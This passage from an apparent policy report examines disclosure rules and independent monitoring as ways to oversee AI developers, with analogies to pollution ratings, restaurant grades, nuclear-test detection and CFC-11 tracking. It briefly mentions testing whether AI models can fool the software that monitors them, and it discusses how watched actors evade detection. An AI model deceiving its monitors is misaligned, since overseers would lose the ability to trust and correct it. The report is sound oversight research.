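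The later results look better but are harder to interpret. Afsah and colleagues follow 120 plants rated Red or Black in December 1995 (more than the 111 in the earlier count, a difference they don't explain). By September 1996, 34 of them, or 28%, had reached Blue or Green. But the count leaves out any Blue plants that fell to Red in the same months, and there was no comparison group. BAPEDAL had also carried out more inspections to make its ratings accurate, so a factory might have cleaned up because it feared ordinary enforcement.

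Afsah and colleagues believe that reputation accounted for most of the scheme's effect, and they offer some anecdotes in support. One factory wanted to list its shares but worried that a bad rating would lower their value. It bought pollution-control equipment, reached Blue within three months and then went public. Several owners learned from the scheme how their own factories were performing. The number of plants that volunteered for a rating rose from 11 to 23, but volunteers were already cleaner than the others on average, so the increase is little evidence of whether ratings change bad polluters. In theory, a plant keeps cutting pollution until the next cut would cost more than the gain in reputation is worth, so a plant whose neighbours and buyers don't care would do nothing.

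Colour ratings can hide improvements from the public that figures in pounds of pollution would show. A Red plant that halves its pollution but remains just above the limit is still Red. Another plant might earn a better colour with a trivial change that takes it across the line. The cut-offs matter as much as the categories, and the best place for them is probably where the harm changes most, if that point is known.

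### Grades in restaurant windows

In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants, a very simple form of disclosure in which each restaurant displayed a letter in its window. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that customers responded to the grades. They also compared hospital admissions for food-borne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and concluded that grading had reduced admissions by 20%. Because of that result, people who study disclosure often use restaurant grades as an example.

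Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the question in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, using more hospital data and new data on illnesses that doctors must report by law. They found that the evidence no longer supported the 20% reduction. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before Los Angeles began grading, so illness there was likely to fall afterwards whatever restaurants did. They also ran placebo tests, applying the same calculation to other Southern California counties that hadn't changed their restaurant grading, and found the same apparent benefit.

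The reanalysis removes the best evidence that grades kept people out of hospital, though it doesn't show that grades have no effect on kitchens. The rise in inspection scores can't replace that evidence, because inspectors award the scores, and some may give a restaurant the benefit of the doubt when one point separates an A from a B. The data can't distinguish cleaner kitchens from more lenient inspectors.

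### Information that fits decisions people already make

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) gives a general condition for targeted transparency to succeed. The new information has to become part of decisions its users already make, and their choices have to become part of decisions the disclosing company already makes. A diner choosing a restaurant sees its hygiene grade at the entrance, and the owner already watches how many tables are full. By contrast, few people regularly have a reason to look up how many pounds of toluene a local factory released the year before last.

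This may explain why investors reacted to the Toxics Release Inventory more visibly than neighbours did. Shareholders decide every day whether to hold or sell, and a new liability affects that decision. The same point also explains why adding detail may do no good. The book examined 18 disclosure policies. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the book's finding that public disclosures often fail or backfire because the information is poor or companies find loopholes.

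In Harrow's case, one way to meet the condition is to start with the forms its audience already uses. A bank that buys AI services already has a form for approving suppliers, and an insurer has one for renewing policies. A dated statement, with an assessor's name on it, that Harrow finished its security tests before its engineers used the model could go straight into either form. A 200-page technical report probably couldn't, unless somebody first turned it into such a statement. Harrow already holds a meeting to approve each launch, and its managers will discuss a missing statement there if they know it will hold up the bank's contract.

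### What AI companies report about themselves

The system cards that developers publish with new models contain plenty of test results, but it is hard to tell what the results mean. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who praised OpenAI for sharing its tests of whether o1-preview, a model from 2024, could help someone make a biological weapon. The tests were supposed to help decide whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, but they used multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for real ability. The analyst couldn't tell from the results whether the model met the definition, and added, "I don't know if OpenAI can tell either."

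The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest attempt to compare companies. (A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model that people can adapt to many uses.) The index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power, risk tests and how people use their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of about 41, down from 58 the year before.

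| Edition | Companies | How the researchers got the information | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Collected what was already public | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 companies, own research on 6; revised indicators | 41 | 95 |

The three averages aren't directly comparable. Much of the rise in 2024 came from companies disclosing previously unpublished facts in the reports they wrote for the index. The 2025 edition changed the indicators and added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), all of which scored in the bottom half. Without these four, the 2025 average calculated from the published scores is roughly 49, so their addition accounts for a good part of the drop.

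Some of the decline seems to be real. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, and a few revised questions are unlikely to explain all of that. Some companies also stopped disclosing facts they had published before. AI21 Labs, one of the most open developers overall, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

Like the Toxics Release Inventory, the index gives equal weight to disclosures of unequal importance. A point for disclosing energy use counts as much as a point for disclosing a dangerous capability, just as the inventory counted a pound of solvent the same as a pound of something deadly. The index also measures openness rather than safety, so a company could score well by fully describing poor practices. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, but that gap doesn't show how their models compare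 in safety.

Even so, the scores give some hints about incentives. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses did much better. They earned around five times as many points as the rest on questions about the data, labour and computing behind a model, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. This fits the condition about existing decisions, since business buyers often have to vet their suppliers. But four companies are a small sample, and they may have fewer secrets worth keeping.

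No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memorization more than ability. Readers who don't know the overlap can't tell how much to trust the reported results, however many the company publishes.

### Promises that left the timing open

The late and missing safety reports of 2025 show what happens when a promise doesn't specify what it requires. Leading developers had told the Biden White House that they would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". Transformer reports that some people argued Google hadn't broken this commitment when it published Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety results late, because the commitment didn't say that a report had to come out with the model. It is also unclear which models count as "significant".

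The delay still drew scrutiny from British lawmakers, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), which also reports that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model. A better promise would have set a deadline, such as the day the first customer gets access, and specified which changes to a model require a new report.

An official disclosure format doesn't guarantee compliance, at least at first. The European Union requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data on a standard template. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no such summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI as of March 2026. It found five from other developers and gave all but Microsoft's, for its Phi model, a passing grade. Small open-source teams had completed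 the template, so it was evidently usable. The large companies had more to lose from listing their sources, especially in copyright cases.

### Three gaps in data disclosure

Shen and colleagues argue that rules on training data rest on three fallacies. They also say it's unclear what each of the transparency index's data indicators is supposed to achieve, even though two of the paper's ten co-authors help run the index.

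The *specification gap* is the difference between a disclosure rule's purpose and the facts it requires. California's AB 2013, for instance, requires developers to state whether their training data include copyrighted material. A novelist learns almost nothing from a yes, because nearly any large collection of internet text includes some. To find out whether a developer used her own book, she would need what Shen and colleagues call membership access, the ability to submit a document and learn whether it is in the training data. They found no current policy that requires it. Checking whether the data represent the population fairly would take even more access, either to a large random sample or to the whole dataset. Rule-makers can close the gap by writing down the question a particular reader must be able to answer, then working out the least information that would answer it.

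The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what a company must disclose and what anyone checks. Advocates of AI transparency often compare it to nutrition labelling, which has been weakly enforced. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration took random samples of food and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

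Training data are harder to check than vitamins. A model may have learned from a document that it never repeats, and it can also reproduce a passage word for word that was not in its training data. So an outsider who can only question the model often can't prove a disclosure false. The paper suggests that rules shouldn't demand statements that nobody can verify, unless they also create some way to verify them. (It also warns that policing disclosure can draw inspectors away from worse misconduct, and cites an earlier study of restaurant grading by Daniel Ho, who is an author of this paper too.)

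The *impact gap* remains even if the facts are relevant and true. Readers may not understand them. They may have no better product to switch to, because most developers train on whatever they can collect from the internet. Companies may also respond unhelpfully. After US law required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, since declaring too much was less likely to bring a penalty than declaring too little. An AI company could likewise name thousands of data sources in no particular order, or describe them all as "publicly available online content". Shen and colleagues want disclosure rules to serve journalists, researchers and charities who can interpret the details for everyone else, which seems more realistic than expecting customers to do it.

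### Choosing measures for models in private use

The same questions are harder to answer for models that companies use in-house, because outsiders have no product to test. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies disclose information about these models' capabilities, uses and safeguards, and about their own internal rules. Among other things, a developer would report how long models usually run without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), what share of changes to its training system a human expert reviews, and whether it has tested models' ability to fool the software that monitors them.

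Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model by the work it does, so a model that writes the code used to train its successor would stay in the reports after its public release. Other writers count a model as internally deployed only if nobody outside the company can use it. Under that definition, the same model would drop out of the reports on the day it was released.

A disclosure rule still needs to specify the unit of measurement. One proposed figure is these models' share of in-house model use, which a company could report in computing operations, processor-hours or tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The share could differ greatly depending on the unit. Suppose these models handle 20% of a company's tokens but need ten times as much computing per token as its other models. They then account for 2 out of every 2.8 units of computing, or about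 71%. A company that could choose its unit each quarter could report whichever share looked less alarming.

The percentage of work reviewed by humans has a similar problem, because a ten-second glance would count as a review. The proposal partly addresses this by also having companies report which review methods they use. It would also have them report scores on two public tests of programming and research skill at least every 90 days, but concedes that the best models may be close to the top of those tests. Once models score near the maximum, the tests can no longer show a large increase in ability.

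Companies would also have reasons to withhold information. Reporting that their models work for days without supervision could attract regulators, and Charnock and colleagues admit that they can't fully remove this worry. Their proposal rests on reasoning and on scattered existing disclosures, not on evidence of how companies respond when asked these questions.

### What vendors wrote when asked

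The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local agencies, asks companies that sell AI to local governments to fill in a FactSheet of 23 open-ended questions about their systems. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who wrote or used them. Two researchers scored each answer from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure) and settled disagreements by discussion.

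Vendors did best at describing what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. One company said only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one FactSheets contained no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. None of the vendors that reported figures, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing, had used a publicly available dataset, so buyers couldn't compare products.

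The interviews suggest why. The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable register, so vendors used them to advertise. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its answers. Some officials cared more about what a product would do for them than about how it worked. The coalition's reviewers mostly checked that a form was complete, not that it was accurate or technically sound. A vendor could therefore join the market by filling every box with praise for its product, and being unusually frank might only have put off customers.

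The format made this easier. An open question about performance let one vendor answer with a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which is a selling point but doesn't measure errors in the reports. Asking for the error rate, the test data and the number of cases would have made such an answer harder to give. Kuehnert and colleagues still see some value in weak answers, because an official can use them to ask better questions. That helps a city negotiating a contract, but it is less help to members of the public, who can't put follow-up questions to the vendor.

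The sample consists of vendors that wanted to join the coalition or sell to its members, and most interviewees worked at small companies. Frontier developers might behave differently because they have larger legal teams and better test data, but also more secrets.

### Signs that a disclosure rule is failing

A disclosure rule can fail even when every company complies with it. One sign of failure is a growing number of documents that nobody uses. Shen and colleagues point out that Americans who take out a federal home loan may face 50 different disclosure forms and still not understand the risk. In 2022 the EPA's website for toxic releases was so complex that the agency urged users to watch a video before trying a simple search. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, had for years turned the data into local rankings on a site called Scorecard, but *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*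 reports that the Fund and most similar groups gave up such work over the past decade. Downloads are a poor measure of use, so it would be better to count the contracts, insurance decisions or official inquiries that relied on a report, and to ask the people involved whether the report changed anything.

Another sign is a figure that improves while the harm does not decrease. Catching this requires measuring something the company wasn't aiming at, which might be unlisted chemicals or waste sent elsewhere for a factory, or a fresh set of questions for an AI model. If Harrow reports that dangerous answers fell from 10% to 1% on a published test, but the rate is 9% on a new test of the same kind, then Harrow has mostly taught the model the published test.

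Missing items are the hardest to notice because nothing on the page draws attention to them. A rule can make them more visible by requiring an answer to every question, even if the answer is "we did not test this". Rule-makers can also ask likely readers, before fixing the format, which fact would change their decision. Harrow's report, for example, could describe its security test at length but omit the date its engineers began using the model, so nobody could tell whether the test came first.

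## Observing an actor that does not cooperate

Outsiders may still be able to discover what Harrow leaves out of its own report. In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian inferred from share prices that lithium was the fusion fuel in the new hydrogen bomb, as Atkinson and O'Bryan recount in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026). The bomb's designers could keep the fuel secret, but someone had to buy the lithium from publicly traded companies.

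Independent observation like this works only if the conduct leaves a trace that is hard to hide. Observers also need to know roughly what they would see if nothing unusual were happening. Alchian could have learned little from a jump in one share price if lithium shares had always fluctuated widely. And the actor being watched must not control the observers or their instruments. Nuclear tests and a banned industrial gas meet these conditions very well, but frontier AI meets them only in part.

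### Listening for nuclear tests

An underground nuclear explosion sends out seismic waves that instruments can pick up thousands of kilometres away. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear test explosions and provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories to detect them.

| Type of station | Planned number | What it picks up | What it can't settle alone |
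|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Waves in the ground | Whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans | Whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the air | Whether the source was a bomb or, say, a meteor |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | Exactly where the material came from |

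When seismometers on several continents record a jolt, the arrival times give its location. The pattern of the waves helps to tell a bomb from an earthquake, because an explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake rock slides along a fault. But a large enough conventional explosion would produce much the same waves as a small nuclear one. Radioactive material can show that the explosion was nuclear, although the wind may take days or weeks to carry it to a station, and sometimes none escapes from the ground. The best evidence is usually radioactive xenon, because it hardly reacts with anything and can seep out through cracks in the rock.

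The network's origins predate the treaty. In 1976 governments set up a group of scientists in Geneva to study how countries could pool their seismic records, and the group ran several international trials over the next two decades. Since then a commission in Vienna has added stations a few at a time, and roughly nine in ten are now running.

The treaty still isn't in force. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and North Korea. Russia ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The stations send their data to member governments anyway, but those governments have no right to inspect a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect.

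Seismic stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was probably smaller than a kiloton. Radioactive evidence was less consistent. A station in northern Canada picked up xenon about two weeks after the 2006 test, but the network found none after the 2009 test. In 2013, a Japanese station detected xenon 55 days after the explosion. Xenon-133, one of the isotopes that can reveal a nuclear test, decays by half about every five days, so less than a thousandth of it was left by then.

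This gave governments that distrust one another the same evidence, and the UN Security Council imposed new sanctions after each test. It also let outsiders check North Korea's claims. In January 2016 the government said it had exploded a hydrogen bomb, but the seismic signal was so small that many experts doubted it. The tests continued despite the monitoring and sanctions, and the last explosion was by far the largest. North Korea announced the tests itself, so the threat of exposure could hardly deter it. In the deterrence condition, p was practically 1, but the expected loss was still less than the government thought a bomb was worth.

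The network may have done more to restrain other countries. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and over the next twenty years only North Korea did so openly. But governments had other reasons not to test, including the diplomatic consequences and the growing usefulness of computer simulations, so it's hard to know how much detection contributed.

### Finding a gas that nobody was supposed to make

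CFC-11 provides better evidence that outside observation can change conduct. Manufacturers once used this gas for refrigeration and to form the bubbles in insulating foam. It destroys the ozone layer, so governments agreed under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, to stop producing it by 2010. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, but old foam and equipment still held a large stock, known as the bank, which leaked slowly. The baseline expectation was that emissions would fall as the bank shrank.

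Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions had risen. The concentration of CFC-11 at remote sites fell by about 0.85% a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only about 0.4% a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

Scientists can work out emissions from such figures because CFC-11 breaks down in the stratosphere at a roughly known rate:

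emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the total amount in the air

The atmosphere held about 5,300 gigagrams of CFC-11 (a gigagram is 1,000 tonnes). With an average lifetime of 57.5 years, about 92 gigagrams broke down each year. But the total fell by only about 23 gigagrams a year, so roughly 69 gigagrams a year must have been entering the air. Using a more careful model, Montzka and colleagues estimated emissions of 67 ± 3 gigagrams a year in 2014–2016, compared with 54 ± 3 in 2002–2012, an increase of 13 ± 5 gigagrams a year, or about a quarter.

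Winds could also have caused the slowdown by carrying less of the gas up to where it breaks down. Several checks pointed to higher emissions instead. Most emissions come from the northern hemisphere and take time to mix into the southern, so new ones should widen the difference in concentration between the two. That difference had grown by 50%, but it didn't grow in computer simulations with constant emissions. Other long-lived gases showed no change as large or as lasting, which made a general shift in the winds less likely. But Montzka and colleagues warned that winds might account for as much as half of the apparent increase in emissions. Later analysis that corrected for the winds still found an increase of 13 ± 7 gigagrams a year.

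Montzka and colleagues also had to rule out possible innocent explanations, such as demolition crews breaking up old foam faster. But that would have required the bank's leak rate to double over 15 years, and the increase should have shown up first in rich countries that used a lot of CFC-11 in the 1970s, such as the United States, where emissions were falling. They concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 and not reporting it.

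### Tracing it to eastern China

The first clue to the source's location came from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, where winds from Asia bring pollution each autumn. After 2012, air samples with higher levels of other industrial gases also began to have higher levels of CFC-11, and weather models run backwards traced that air to eastern Asia. Hawaii is too far from there for its measurements to locate the source precisely.

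Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source of the CFC-11 emissions in 2019 with frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. These stations are downwind of eastern China but outside Chinese control. When polluted air arrives, a weather model can estimate which areas it crossed, and many such episodes together give a rough map of emissions. The team attributed at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern mainland China. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), a later assessment for the Montreal Protocol, put eastern China's increase at 7 ± 4 gigagrams a year, or 60 ± 40% of the global increase. Nobody has located the rest. Few stations cover Africa, South America or other parts of Asia, so the evidence is strongest for eastern China, which happened to have good stations nearby.

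Air samples can't identify a factory. Doing so took undercover work by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group whose investigators bought chemicals through online channels and tested them, according to Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*. In *Blowing It* (2018), EIA blamed Chinese makers of insulating foam, citing evidence from 18 companies in 10 provinces. Company executives had described the practice as common throughout the industry. EIA estimated China's emissions at 10,307 to 12,165 tonnes a year, within the range consistent with the atmospheric data.

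EIA also identified a plausible motive for using CFC-11. China had tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012, and in 2013 it began phasing out one of the legal substitutes for CFC-11. Prices of the substitutes rose, which made the banned gas attractive again. The foam industry had many small firms, and inspectors who weren't expecting CFC-11 to return had neither the equipment nor the procedures to find it.

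### Why emissions fell again

Global emissions fell by 18 ± 6 gigagrams between 2018 and 2019, to about their pre-2013 level. Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30% of the drop. According to Chipperfield and colleagues, the episode will delay ozone recovery by only 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and by 0.5 to 3.1 years in the Antarctic ozone hole.

The order of events suggests that publicity mattered. Montzka and colleagues published their findings in May 2018, and by 25 June UN Environment (2018) had reported that investigations by EIA and the *New York Times* pointed to eight factories in China. Delegates to the Montreal Protocol met in July. China had received more from the Protocol's fund than any other country, and Yang recounts that Japan's delegate questioned whether rich countries could keep paying into it if such production continued.

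China's delegation praised the scientists but condemned EIA for spreading "baseless accusations". It reported no evidence against nine of the 19 companies that EIA had named to the authorities. It said one other was awaiting test results and nine were still under investigation. Between August and October, however, inspectors visited 1,172 companies, and in November China admitted that its monitoring of ozone-depleting chemicals was extremely weak. In 2019 China ran a second campaign, using portable detectors and a hotline that offered rewards for tips. It even invited EIA to discuss how to improve enforcement. Other governments never formally blamed or penalised China.

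The inspections found little CFC-11. The 2018 campaign detected it in the products of ten companies and two production sites, which accounted for 29.9 tonnes, about 0.2% of the estimated annual increase in global emissions. Inspectors later caught a company called Minghe that had bought and used 849.5 tons, the trade publication Cooling Post reported. The campaign probably worked mostly by deterring producers and users who were never caught.

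Production of CFC-11 may have started to decline in 2017, before the discovery became public. Carbon tetrachloride is a raw material for CFC-11, and factories often make CFC-12 alongside CFC-11. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China fell one to two years before emissions of CFC-11 did. CFC-11 could have kept leaking from foam-makers for a while after production fell, as they used up their stock. If so, publicity can't have caused the whole decline, although it may have sped it up and stopped producers from starting again.

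The Protocol, the publicity and Chinese enforcement played different roles, though nobody can measure how much each contributed. The Protocol made production illegal, gave scientists their baseline and gave other governments a forum for complaints. Chinese officials could raid and close factories, and had already been doing so. According to China Daily, they handled 14 cases involving CFC-11 between 2010 and mid-2018 and seized 84 tonnes, a tiny amount compared with what was reaching the air. Publicity seems to have turned this from a minor policing matter into a national campaign within about three months. This is good evidence that information can make legal enforcement more effective, but very little evidence that information can replace it.

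Another gas, HFC-23, shows how much depends on the response to what monitoring finds. It is a by-product of making a refrigerant, and governments have agreed to report and reduce it. Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero (2026), in *Expanding the Watch*, report that emissions in 2023 were around 14,200 tonnes, when known sources should have produced 1,600 to 3,700. The gap has persisted for years although everyone involved knows about it. The advocacy group NRDC is more hopeful. Its *World Ozone and Climate Treaty Needs More Eyes on the Sky* reports that levels in the air have started to fall under international scrutiny, though it agrees that a gap remains.

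Even in the successful case, CFC-11 emissions began rising in 2013 and the public did not learn of it until 2018. A five-year delay was tolerable for the ozone layer, but an AI developer could train and replace several generations of models in that time.

### Data centres and chips

Training an AI model releases no distinctive gas, but it uses a lot of electricity, and a large data centre is hard to hide. Satellite images, which are already used for alerts about deforestation and methane leaks, can show the buildings, substation and cooling equipment. Local permits may list the back-up generators. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines satellite images with permits and company announcements to estimate the size of the biggest AI data centres.

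Cooling is especially useful because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that the building must remove. Suppose an observer counts 500 cooling units on Harrow's roof and knows that each can remove 0.3 megawatts of heat. The site can run at up to about 150 megawatts. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment, that's enough for 100,000 chips. (The numbers are invented.) The estimate is an upper limit, because Harrow may have installed spare cooling or left half the halls empty. Pictures from successive months can show construction but not how heavily the chips are used.

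Sales records offer a separate check. Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so their sales limit how many can exist. An observer could subtract the chips in known data centres from the total sold, much as the CFC-11 researchers compared the gas in the air with the gas that known sources could explain. But the result could have a large margin of error. If manufacturers have sold a million chips and observers can locate 900,000, give or take 80,000, then between 20,000 and 180,000 are missing, and most of those may be in small companies' offices or in warehouses. Sales records also list only the first buyer, who may have resold the chips or may rent them out by the hour.

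Both methods work best on large, concentrated projects. Harrow could divide its 150 megawatts among 30 sites of 5 megawatts each, which would look much more like ordinary commercial buildings. Training would be slower and the links between sites would be expensive, but a government determined to hide a project might accept that.

A hidden project may also need less power as methods improve. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that pace held and the chips stayed the same, a job that took 150 megawatts today would take about 19 megawatts in two years and a little over 2 in four. Better chips would reduce the power needed further. A project that small could only match abilities that the leading developers had reached years earlier, so satellites are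 much better suited to detecting somebody who could overtake the leaders than somebody who could reach a fixed level of danger.

### Testing released models

After a model is released, an outsider can send it dangerous requests, compare its answers with the developer's claims, repeat the test later and publish the results without the developer's permission. A developer that falsely claimed its model refused to help with cyberattacks would therefore risk being exposed.

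But such tests come too late to affect the decision to release, and they reveal more about what the model does than about how the company behaved. If Harrow's model turns out to be harmless, a tester can't tell whether Harrow ran its promised safety test or was just lucky. A developer can also change the version behind its service without notice, or block a tester's account. Publishing the model so that anyone can run a copy solves only these last two problems.

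### Looking for AI in government documents

Governments are harder to observe than companies in some ways, because they may use AI for planning or intelligence and publish nothing about it. American agencies have to list their uses of AI, but defence, intelligence and other national-security uses are exempt. In a pilot study published in July 2026, Atkinson and O'Bryan tried to get around this by looking for signs of AI-assisted writing in documents that governments had published for other reasons.

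Researchers collected 3,068 documents from ten sources, six Chinese and four American, and ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text an AI model wrote. Documents from 2021, before AI writing tools were widely available, served as the baseline. The average share of text that Pangram flagged that year was close to zero in all ten sources. By 2026 it had reached 7% for the Chinese sources (margin of error 2% to 12%) and 5% for the American ones (1% to 11%). Four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant signal.

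Scores differed between sources within each country. China's internet regulator, which writes many of the country's rules on AI, had the highest score at 13%, followed by its science ministry at 11%. The highest American scores came from an army journal (10%) and from news items by the defence research agency DARPA (8%). The American sources closest to AI policy showed no signal. Some of these samples are very small, with only 13 documents from DARPA and five from the White House science office in 2026.

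The method has some of the strengths of air sampling, since it is cheap, anyone can repeat it, and governments don't have to cooperate. But it detects AI in published prose, and a positive result may mean only that a press officer used AI to help with a paragraph. It can't yet identify which model the writer used or reliably distinguish drafting from editing, and there is little independent evidence of how well Pangram works in Chinese. Pangram also helped fund the study. Atkinson and O'Bryan treat the scores as a reason to look more closely at a source, which seems about right.

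### What stays invisible

A data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a new model, running an old one for customers or using one to write code for Harrow's own engineers. An improved training method might double what the company gets from its chips without adding any cooling fans. Choices about training data and internal safeguards can't be seen from outside either.

A skipped safety test is even harder to detect from outside. The test might use so little of the site's computing that its absence would be lost in normal daily variation. Observers also lack a baseline for spotting a violation. Any new production of CFC-11 was a violation, whereas AI companies are supposed to train and run models. Outside observation can therefore show that Harrow has the means to build something dangerous, and perhaps when it might be ready, but seldom whether Harrow is being careful.

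Rule-makers can write a rule so that outsiders can observe more of the conduct it covers. A limit on how much computing power a company may install would be far easier to check from outside than a promise to train models responsibly. But the limit might also restrict harmless work and miss a small, dangerous project. Rule-makers have to decide how much precision to give up for a rule that outsiders can check.

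### False alarms, wrong suspects and evasion

Observers who search for rare events will raise many false alarms. Suppose analysts screen 1,000 large buildings, two of which contain secret data centres. If their method detects 90% of the secret ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag about 12 buildings, and about ten of those will be false alarms. The network that monitors nuclear tests has the same problem with earthquakes. In August 1997 some American officials suspected a Russian test after a small tremor near the Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya. Further analysis placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the site, and it was almost certainly an earthquake. Records from other stations helped to clear Russia. A company accused because of a satellite picture may have only its own records to offer in its defence.

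Observers may also detect an event correctly but misidentify who was responsible. The atmospheric evidence on CFC-11 pointed to a region, and it would have looked the same whether Chinese officials had approved the production or, as seems more likely, knew nothing about it. A data centre may belong to one company, stand on another's land and run a third company's models. Even a correct report may do harm if readers draw the wrong conclusion from it. Atkinson and O'Bryan worry that evidence of one government adopting AI could encourage its rivals to hurry.

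An actor that knows how it is being monitored can try to evade detection. A country could set off a nuclear device inside a large underground cavity, which in theory can weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to about 70, so a one-kiloton explosion would look like one of about 14 tonnes. Yang points out that makers of banned gases could move to regions without monitoring stations. Governments that dislike what an AI-text detector finds could tell their staff to rewrite the drafts. Rewriting takes very little effort, so the pilot's method may work best while few officials know about it.

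Physical evasion is more expensive and tends to leave new traces. Digging the cavity produces a lot of rubble, and gas may still leak out. Harrow's 30 small sites would each need builders, electricians and a supply of chips, so many more people would know something odd was going on, and any of them might talk.

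## Getting information from inside: staff and auditors

An engineer at Harrow would know that the safety test never ran, and an auditor with access to the test records could find out. But the engineer depends on Harrow for a salary, and the auditor may depend on it for fees, computing power and permission to come back. Anyone who wants reliable information from either of them has to deal with that dependence first.

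### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to pass the warning on to other airlines.

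The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. It was asking pilots to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so they had good reason to keep quiet. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which does aviation research but can't punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System still works in much the same way:

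1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or member of a cabin crew sends NASA an account of something that went wrong, with a name and phone number on a separate strip of the form.
2. Experienced analysts read the report and may phone the reporter for details.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy.
4. The analysts remove names and anything else that might identify somebody, such as the airline or the exact date.
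5. The report can then go into a public database. If it describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else could fix it.

If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, the reporter can produce the strip. The FAA may still record a violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence if the mistake was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and doesn't show that the reporter is unfit for the job. The reporter must also have sent the form within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude therefore has a selfish reason to report the error, because radar may already have recorded it.

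NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which it turns into safety alerts, a monthly newsletter and studies of recurring problems. Names would add little to any of these. A chart that misleads one crew will probably mislead another, whoever they are, and a pilot who feared being named might never mention the chart. By withholding names, NASA gives up the chance to shame a careless airline and learns about errors that nobody else saw. (The reports can't show how common an error is, because people choose whether to send them. If reports of runway mix-ups double, pilots may be making more mistakes or just reporting more of them.)

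The system also relies on legal enforcement, because immunity is worth having only because the FAA can impose a penalty. The law therefore helps produce the information, which makes the system harder to copy for AI. The threat to Harrow's engineer comes from her employer, and no agency can promise to stop Harrow from firing her unless a whistleblower statute gives it that power. Removing names also protects an engineer in a team of twelve far less than a pilot among hundreds of thousands.

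### Staff who want the company exposed

A whistleblower's report has to name the company, because the whistleblower hopes somebody will stop or punish what that company is doing. Whistleblowers also need evidence in case the company denies the accusation, and this often means internal documents they have promised to keep confidential. The company can therefore often accuse them of mishandling information, sometimes correctly, and outsiders may struggle to tell a legitimate dismissal from a reprisal.

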